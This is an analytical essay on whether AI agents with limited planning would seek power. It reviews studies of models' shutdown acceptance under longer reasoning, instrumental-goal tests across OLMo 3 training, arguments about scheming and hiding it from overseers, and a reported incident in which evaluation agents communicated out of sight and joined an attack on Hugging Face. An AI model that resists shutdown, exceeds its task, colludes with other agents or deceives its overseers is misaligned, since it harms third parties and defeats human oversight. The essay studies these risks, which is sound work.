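If a model reasons at length about being shut down and concludes that it would rather stay on, it may have worked out that it can't achieve anything once it is off, which would be instrumental convergence. Or it may have picked up the way people write about death. A brain-like agent that has never read human writing could still come to prefer staying on for the first reason, but not for the second.

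The same caution applies to reassuring results. A language model may stay honest because it copied honest people, and a brain-like agent might never have learned that way. Results from language models should carry over better to brain-like agents the more reinforcement learning has shaped the models, though nobody knows how much of this training is needed.

### Longer reasoning and shutdown

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long models reasoned before answering multiple-choice questions about their own survival. In one question, they told the model that its developers had built a better assistant and would unplug it, and asked whether it was okay with that. They gave some models a reasoning budget of between 0 and 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text). For others, including OpenAI's o3, they set reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

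As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at around 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. Most of the study's other safety tests showed no clear trend in any model, so the Sonnet 4 result is an exception within the study, and it covers only one model from 2025.

Without a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged some preference for continuing but discussed shutdown in practical terms, for example as a sensible way to deal with a system that wasn't working. With 16,384, it used more emotional language and described "a deep reluctance" to lose the ability to interact and help. Losing the ability to help is the sort of reason that instrumental convergence predicts. But the model also often questioned whether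 its preference was real or simulated, and it took no action to avoid being shut down.

Most of the fall in shutdown acceptance from 60% to 47% could come from answers becoming less consistent, since a model that answered by tossing a coin would accept shutdown 50% of the time. Some independent support comes from Hägele and colleagues, who repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected and got a different response nearly every time.

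Longer reasoning also caused mistakes on questions unrelated to survival. In one test, the model was told it had an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statements about probability, and asked to count the fruit. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it barely reasoned, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with longer reasoning. In another test, the model had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model examples of other students' grades largely corrected this.

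*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra reasoning helps when it produces varied attempts and the system has a reliable way to check them. The grade examples gave Opus 4 such a check. A question about how a model feels about being unplugged has no reference answer to check against, so the model could keep saying more about its feelings with nothing to correct it.

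### Longer reasoning and consistency

An agent that seeks power over a long period has to keep its efforts pointed in roughly the same direction. Hägele and colleagues investigated whether models that reason for longer go wrong in a consistent way, as an agent with the wrong goal might, or in a different way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two models each answer a question four times, and the right answer is 10. The first model answers 14 every time, so its average squared error is 16, and all of it is bias. The second answers 6, 14, 6 and 14. Its average squared error is also 16, but its average answer is right, so all of the error is variance. The researchers call variance divided by total error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

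They applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Models were more incoherent on the questions they reasoned about longest. This might only mean that hard questions produce scattered answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though both were right about equally often.

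When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The conflict resembles the one in the cooperation experiments. Attempts that happen to run long are not a random sample, just as the students who met the deadline were not, because a model may write more when an attempt has already gone wrong. Changing the budget is closer to assigning students to a deadline at random, so it gives better evidence about extra thinking, which on that evidence makes most of these models slightly more consistent.

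Making models larger had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As they made the networks larger, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps.

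Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. That would reduce the risk from long plans for gaining power, because an agent whose aims keep changing is unlikely to complete one.

But their tasks had clear right answers and, in their judgement, rewards that matched what people wanted. They worry that with a badly chosen reward, most of the error would become consistent as models improved. Variation between attempts also doesn't measure how coherent each attempt is. An agent could pick a different aim each time it starts and still seek power every time, like the Pac-Man player who steers towards a random ending.

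A system can also reduce variance by combining several attempts. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They note that this is usually impractical for actions in the world, because an agent can't reset the world and try again. The agent could still average over plans before acting.

### Instrumental goals at different stages of training

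In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced 76 tasks to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks cover behaviour such as a model avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted conduct. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same tasks to follow one open model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through its training.

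The developers of OLMo 3 trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 versions from different points in this training. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the judgements.

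| Version of the model | Tasks with instrumental behaviour, out of 76 | Share | How often the judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After paired answers | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 69.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% | 80.3% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

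Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 also looks doubtful, because the versions tested just before and after it scored 34.2% and 38.2%, and the two judges agreed at the peak hardly more often than if both had guessed at random. The later decline is clearer. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after the example answers to 22.4% at the end. The larger model had a higher rate than the smaller one at both points, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

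Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone, and may narrow what it tends to write. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning did not make OLMo 3 more inclined to seek reward, although one training run of o3 did have that effect. What a model is trained on may matter more than whether it is trained with reinforcement learning.

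The experimenters' limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also explain why the rate fell. Reinforcement learning often leads models to reason at greater length, so the limit may have cut off later versions before they reached a plan. The rate would then have fallen even if the model's inclinations had not changed.

The tasks also reduce how much the model has to search for a strategy. In one, the model helps organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt then asks for its plans, including any steps that people might not immediately notice, so the model doesn't have to come up with the idea of secrecy itself. The tasks therefore measure whether a model will go along with a suggestion more than whether it would think of one, and they record what it writes rather than what it does.

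### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had the limited task of breaking into a piece of test software and retrieving some data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal answers.

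Wanting a passing score on a task that would soon be over was enough to lead the agents to seek unauthorised access, information and help from one another. They pursued these convergent strategies over several days. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

The agents in the incident also searched together. One agent started the main channel the others used to communicate, and later arrivals could build on its work instead of repeating it. According to METR, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Some agents even risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. Such a contribution to a common project would have counted as cooperation in the four-dollar game, but here the project included an attack on another company.

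Better thinking might have prevented part of it. The agents had found a shortcut early, but they kept working to get past a further check that they believed the scorer would make. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. Limits on what an agent knows usually make it worse at gaining power, but they can also give it a mistaken reason to try.

Nobody varied how long the agents could think, so the incident doesn't show whether more thought made them more willing to attack. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not investigate earlier incidents during training, so some of the agents' behaviour may have been a habit that training had already rewarded, rather than something the agents worked out in July.

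### Changed ends or new strategies

If Bob thinks for an hour and then takes his neighbour's car, he may have stopped caring about his neighbour, or he may only just have noticed the key. One way to tell is to point out the key before he starts thinking. If he would have taken the car at once, the hour only helped him find a way to do it. If he would have refused at first, the hour changed or overrode his reasons for refusing. He may have a new goal, or he may have been held back by a habit rather than a goal and reasoned his way past it.

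The cooperation experiments come close to this test because the players learned about the selfish option before the clock started. Their choices hardly changed on average, so the experiments give little evidence that brief reflection changes people's ends or removes a habit of kindness. Among the AI studies, Sonnet 4's answers about shutdown are the best candidate for a change in ends, since the question named the choice and only the amount of reasoning varied. But the change was in the model's self-reports, and less consistent answers could account for much of it.

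The Hugging Face incident gives the clearest evidence about strategies. The agents pursued a limited aim, a passing score, by means that their developers had neither intended nor prevented. That aim can explain their behaviour without any change in their goals. The Sokoban network also found a useful way to pursue a fixed, limited aim, on a tiny scale, when it paced to gain time.

The consistency results don't show a change in a model's ends or its strategies, because its mistakes can become more scattered while both stay the same. The OLMo 3 results don't separate these two kinds of change. They come from versions of a model with different training, and a version that writes less about deception could be less willing to deceive, less likely to think of deceiving, or less likely to mention it.

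An experiment could test whether longer thinking changes an agent's goals or only helps it find ways to pursue them. It would give the same agent different amounts of time in a setting where it could really gain power, and tell it about the available routes in only half the trials. If extra time changed what the agent did only when it had to find the routes itself, its goals probably stayed the same. That would be little reassurance if those goals already favoured taking power.

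## Whether developers or the agent itself would remove the limits

If an agent's goals favour taking power, its limits protect people only while it has them. Developers might remove the limits because an agent without them is more useful, or the agent might remove them by improving itself. These two possibilities have begun to overlap, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

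### Why developers want agents that plan

Byrnes accepts that an AI can be safe because it is good at only one thing. A Go program can't blackmail anyone, since it can't reason about blackmail. But it also can't run a company for years or found a new science, and he expects people to keep working until they have AI that can. He doesn't think the narrow systems will help make the later ones safe.

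*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that an agent with human limits on planning could still achieve a great deal. It points out that people invented science, industry and everything else in the modern economy with the same brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa. An AI that planned only as well as one person could do something similar much faster if its developers ran many copies. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year.

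Copying doesn't remove every limit, though. Byrnes imagines a long line of capable adults living a century before linear algebra was invented. Each has one hour to work on inventing it and can leave notes for the next. Byrnes thinks they would fail no matter how many took part, because an hour is too short to absorb the concepts accumulated in the notes. A thousand copies of an agent that forgets everything after an hour might get stuck in the same way.

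Copies would also need compatible goals. Byrnes notes that ruthless copies could cooperate if their goals were not about themselves in particular. If every copy of Bob wanted the neighbour's car for itself, they would fight over it.

### Whether honesty would still pay

An agent without these limits might still behave well if behaving well got it more of what it wanted. Byrnes doubts that this would last. He compares a person ruthlessly driven to have many grandchildren with a person who has ordinary feelings, such as love. If the ordinary person does anything that reliably leads to more grandchildren, the ruthless person can notice and do the same, and so should end up with at least as many.

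Evolution is a possible counterexample to this argument, because it gave people love and curiosity instead of a ruthless drive to have grandchildren. Byrnes's explanations are that evolution had no way to build such a drive into the brain, and that people plan too poorly over the long term to be very effective ruthless agents anyway. He thinks neither explanation would apply to the training of advanced AI.

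The second explanation gives the objection from bounded agents a lot of support. If people do better with real affection than by calculating when to fake it, then an AI that plans about as well as a person might also do better with it. The ruthless agent can copy a strategy only once it plans well enough to see that the strategy works.

A commenter on the post argued that honesty can work better than cheating when chances to cheat safely are rare and the punishment is severe. The commenter expected to fail badly if they pretended to care about friends and exploited them whenever it seemed safe, because people are good at reading each other and keeping two stories straight takes effort.

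Suppose an agent earns 10 for each job it does honestly. When it cheats, it earns 12 if it isn't caught and loses 50 if it is. Cheating earns more on average when the chance of getting caught is below about 3%. An agent that could recognise those occasions without extra effort would cheat on them and work honestly the rest of the time, as Byrnes expects.

But recognising the jobs where cheating is safe takes thought. Suppose cheating is completely safe on one job in a hundred, and finding those jobs gains the agent an average of 0.02 per job. If checking each job uses time worth 0.1, an agent with a habit of honesty earns more. Mistakes strengthen the case for the habit. An agent that cheated and got caught on one job in a thousand would lose an average of 0.06 per job, three times what it gained.

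So a bounded agent could do better by being honest out of habit. But with ten times the computing power, checking would reduce the agent's payoff by only 0.01, and an agent that rarely made mistakes would do better by looking for chances to cheat. The habit would then last only if those chances became rarer or harder to recognise.

The commenter expected that to happen, because developers could use better AI to catch cheating, look inside the agent and run experiments on it. Byrnes replied that keeping up two stories is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss a television character and then the actor who plays them. He thinks lying tires most people emotionally, because they aren't ruthless. A superintelligent AI could also ask itself what its overseers would look for, and behave accordingly whenever they might be watching.

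He grants that looking inside the AI could change things, but he is not optimistic. If developers found that a model was scheming and trained a new one in the same way, he would expect the same result. If they trained the model until the signs of scheming disappeared, it might only have learned to hide them. This seems right if the developers have no better training method. But even if they couldn't fix the scheming, detecting it could lead them not to deploy the model, and a ruthless agent would gain little from a plan that kept it from being deployed.

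### Whether good character survives learning

Another commenter put more hope in *character training*, which teaches a model a personality and principles. It could produce an AI that invents things or runs a business but avoids anything very dangerous. The commenter thought the character would more likely than not last if developers kept reinforcing it, but was less sure about superintelligence.

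Byrnes's doubts are about what he calls open-ended continual learning. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it thousands of years later to find whole new sciences. He doesn't think today's kind of model could do this. He thinks a model that could would have to keep updating itself on its own discoveries, using some test to decide which to keep, and that this test would act as a goal. As the updates piled up, the influence of the human writing it was first trained on would shrink towards nothing, and the model would end up ruthlessly pursuing whatever passed the test.

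The reply was that developers can keep adding character training as the model learns. Suppose one unit of training gives a model a good character, and the model then learns from 99 units of its own discoveries, so that the original training is only 1% of the total. If developers instead add one unit of character training for every 19 units of discoveries, character training stays near 5% of the total however long the model keeps learning.

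A constant share doesn't guarantee constant influence, because the other 95% might reward the opposite behaviour whenever the two conflict. The commenter also argued that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have. If Bob learns to negotiate to support his family, he will usually notice when a deal would harm them. An AI that learned this way might become a better planner without becoming ruthless. Nobody has run anything like the sealed box, so neither side has a decisive result.

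### Amodei and a critic

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof that AI will destroy humanity. He says this argument for power-seeking assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. He still regards power-seeking as a real risk, based on a more moderate argument.

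One critic answered that, regardless of what current models are like, power is useful in markets, biology, computer security and many kinds of conflict between people. The critic concluded that an AI with no tendency to seek power in any form would be too weak to do what its developers wanted. Even if someone built a powerful AI without this tendency, someone else could build a stronger one that had it, probably with less effort.

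A reader who defended Amodei gave the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would raise its chances of finishing some software, and still just write the software, because training had shaped it to write code. The reader compared it to a person who can't fault an argument for seizing power but isn't moved by it. Experts in many fields also work mostly by recognising the right move, and novices make more mistakes by trying to reason everything out.

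The critic thought experts in settled fields were the wrong place to look, and suggested fields with fierce competition and few rules. This is a fair point about an agent that faces rivals. But a customer who wants software has no use for an agent that takes over other people's servers to write it, so the market rewards long and difficult work more directly than it rewards seizing power. Such work can still lead an agent to seize power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had been given only limited tasks, some of which were impossible.

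### How long a task AI agents can finish

Developers have already built agents that can do longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a measure called the *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success according to the curve.

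*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were not hard enough. Seven doublings from 16 hours would give 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. That would take a little over four years if the horizon doubled every seven months, or 28 months if it doubled every four.

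A time horizon doesn't measure how many steps ahead an agent plans or how far into the future it cares about outcomes. A model might finish a 16-hour task by taking one sensible step after another, without planning far ahead. But METR requires the parts of each task to be connected, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A time horizon is therefore some evidence of whether an agent can carry out a long plan, but very little evidence of whether it would want to.

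The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

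A newer METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) covers longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful.

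The gap looks larger in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, an extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026, whereas the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Comparing the same models narrows the gap to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Critics have suggested to Naam that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

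An agent can often complete much longer tasks than it can complete reliably. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. For a plan to gain power, reliability may matter more than the longest task an agent has finished. If a plan has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success, and any failure ruins it, the plan works about 11% of the time. An agent would do much better if it could notice its failures and try again, but it would seldom get a second chance in a coup.

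### Self-improvement as a convergent strategy

An agent might also remove its own limits. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself. A chess program that could rewrite its own code to play better would win more games, and a program with the goal of curing a disease would find the cure sooner. He expected such systems to try to become more rational, because an agent that chooses badly achieves less of what it values.

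Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* also lists cognitive enhancement among the convergent strategies, but says an agent might not want to become more intelligent if the improvement took too much time and effort, or if it could rely on good advice. For example, Bob has little reason to study maps if he can get directions from his phone.

In later work, Omohundro described how the best design for a system changes as its computing resources grow. A system with very few resources does best with fixed responses to what it senses. With more resources, it benefits from learning, then from reasoning about consequences, and then from improving itself. It approaches full rationality only when resources are plentiful. On this view, habits are the right design for an agent with few resources, and the agent should replace them as its resources grow.

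This is plausible for an agent in unfamiliar situations, but extra resources can also improve its habits. In chess, a large network that has learned from millions of searches can play very well without searching. An agent with more resources may therefore be able to deliberate more, but also have habits good enough that much of the time it doesn't need to.

A satisficer, an agent that settles for "good enough", might not avoid self-improvement either. Satisficers tend to seek power when most of the outcomes they know about require it. Stuart Armstrong adds that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, or build one, because a maximiser with the same goal is very likely to meet the satisficer's threshold. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among 20 acceptable options, one of which is to become a maximiser. It has a 5% chance of picking that option the first time, but a maximiser has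 no reason to change back, so the chance that it has become one rises to about 92% if it faces the same choice 50 times.

Self-improvement would not remove every kind of short horizon. If an agent discounts the future at a steady rate, that rate is part of what it wants, so it would judge a more patient version of itself to be making worse choices. It might learn to plan a hundred steps ahead and still not care about outcomes that distant.

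People don't discount the future at a steady rate. Someone who is impatient now but plans to be patient next year can predict that they will be impatient then too, so if they could edit their own mind, they would have a reason to make their future self more patient. A brain-like agent that discounted as people do could therefore lengthen its own horizon so that its later self follows through on its plans.

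### Finding self-improvement in the first place

Relying on self-improvement to remove the limits is somewhat circular, because self-improvement is itself a strategy that the agent has to find before it can follow. An agent too bound by habit to think of taking over a warehouse may, for the same reason, not think of rewriting itself.

The objection works against a single large improvement that takes many unfamiliar steps and helps only at the end, but it is much weaker against small improvements. The Sokoban network, for example, learned to gain thinking time by pacing. Small improvements can also make larger ones easier to find. Suppose Bob can keep three steps of a plan in his head. Writing a list takes only one step and helps the same day. With the list he can follow an eight-step plan, which might be enough to find and finish an evening course in accounting.

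This can stop if the next useful improvement takes twelve steps, because Bob's list won't get him there. An early loss can also put him off. For example, learning to type properly makes a person slower for weeks, so someone with a horizon of a few days would keep typing with two fingers.

People have mostly overcome such gaps by copying. Only a few societies invented writing independently, and the rest learned it from others. Writing lets people follow plans too long to remember, and calendars and checklists prompt the next step when habit would not. Delegation goes further, because it replaces a person's own search with someone else's. A business owner who has never thought more than a month ahead can hire an accountant who thinks in decades. These aids leave the brain unchanged, and people can use them without being able to invent them.

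An AI agent that runs almost entirely on habit could still have a habit of passing hard problems to a planning program. Training would reinforce that habit whenever the program's answers brought more reward. The agent's own planning depth would then be a poor guide to how far ahead its actions were aimed. Language models are also trained on many descriptions of self-improvement, so they don't have to come up with the idea themselves.

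The circularity objection is weakest where developers assign the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An agent whose job is to make AI systems plan further ahead doesn't need to discover that this would be useful, or even want it. It might produce a successor that lacks its own limits by doing what it was told. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that learn by their own trial and error and whose developers don't use them for AI research.

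### Which habits a reflective agent would keep

An agent that could change itself would have to decide what to change. People who reflect on their habits don't drop all of them. Someone might work hard to quit smoking but be glad that brushing their teeth takes no thought. Bob might examine his habit of leaving other people's cars alone and decide he likes it.

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set out in 2022, gives a reason to expect this. It holds that rewards build up many separate influences on an agent's decisions, called *shards*, each active in certain situations. A person might have one shard that draws them to sweet food and another that moves them to help friends. When an agent considers a plan, including a plan to change itself, its shards push it towards or away from the plan depending on the expected results. The shard for helping friends would therefore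 push the person away from a change that would make them stop helping friends.

But a shard can oppose a change only if the agent foresees what the change will do and the shard is active at the time. Since a learned aversion may not extend to unfamiliar actions, an agent that strongly disliked deleting other people's files might have no aversion to a technical edit to its own code that would remove the dislike. An agent with limited foresight could therefore lose a good habit without deciding to. A better planner would be more likely to foresee the loss, so greater capability could help preserve habits that the agent values.

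Reflection could also change the values themselves. Richard Ngo describes a process he calls *value systematisation*, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Suppose Bob keeps promises, returns what he borrows and doesn't take his neighbour's car. He might come to see all three as ways of respecting other people, and then start respecting people in situations where he had no habit to guide him. Or he might see them as ways of keeping a good reputation, which would give him no reason to leave the car alone when nobody could find out.

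Both principles fit everything Bob has done so far, just as "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fitted the CoinRun agent's training. The kinder principle isn't clearly the simpler one. On Ngo's account, an agent could also keep some of its particular values even though a simpler principle would explain most of them, as many people do when a moral theory requires something they find monstrous.

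Even a ruthless agent would keep honest habits for as long as they served its goals. It would endorse them only as tools, so it would drop them once checking for chances to cheat took little enough effort. An agent's endorsement reliably preserves a good habit only if the agent values the behaviour for its own sake, and habits, short horizons and limited search cannot make it do so.

### How quickly the limits could go

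Even an agent that wanted to improve itself might do so slowly. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. For example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance. This is consistent with full search, where a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only about two steps when there are 30 options at each step.

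Even with diminishing returns, progress can speed up or slow down, depending on how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement makes research twice as fast. If each is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each is three times as hard as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27.

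The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), its main finding is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

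Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against Thorstad's argument, at least for the near future. But outsiders can't check METR's conclusion well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that, by naive extrapolation, the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year if it compounds.

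A small experiment found a gain of similar size. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

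Parts of research that AI doesn't speed up could still limit the overall pace. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, research overall goes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would at most double the pace. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

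Computing power is another possible bottleneck, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. But according to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. AI systems that find better training methods might therefore produce some gains without waiting for new chips.

The limits may therefore disappear at different speeds. Developers can train an agent quickly on work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics, where METR finds the fastest progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Taking power from people who resist depends heavily on judging how they will react, and an agent gets few chances to practise that. But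 it could make a lot of progress by breaking into computers, where it can check immediately whether each step has worked.
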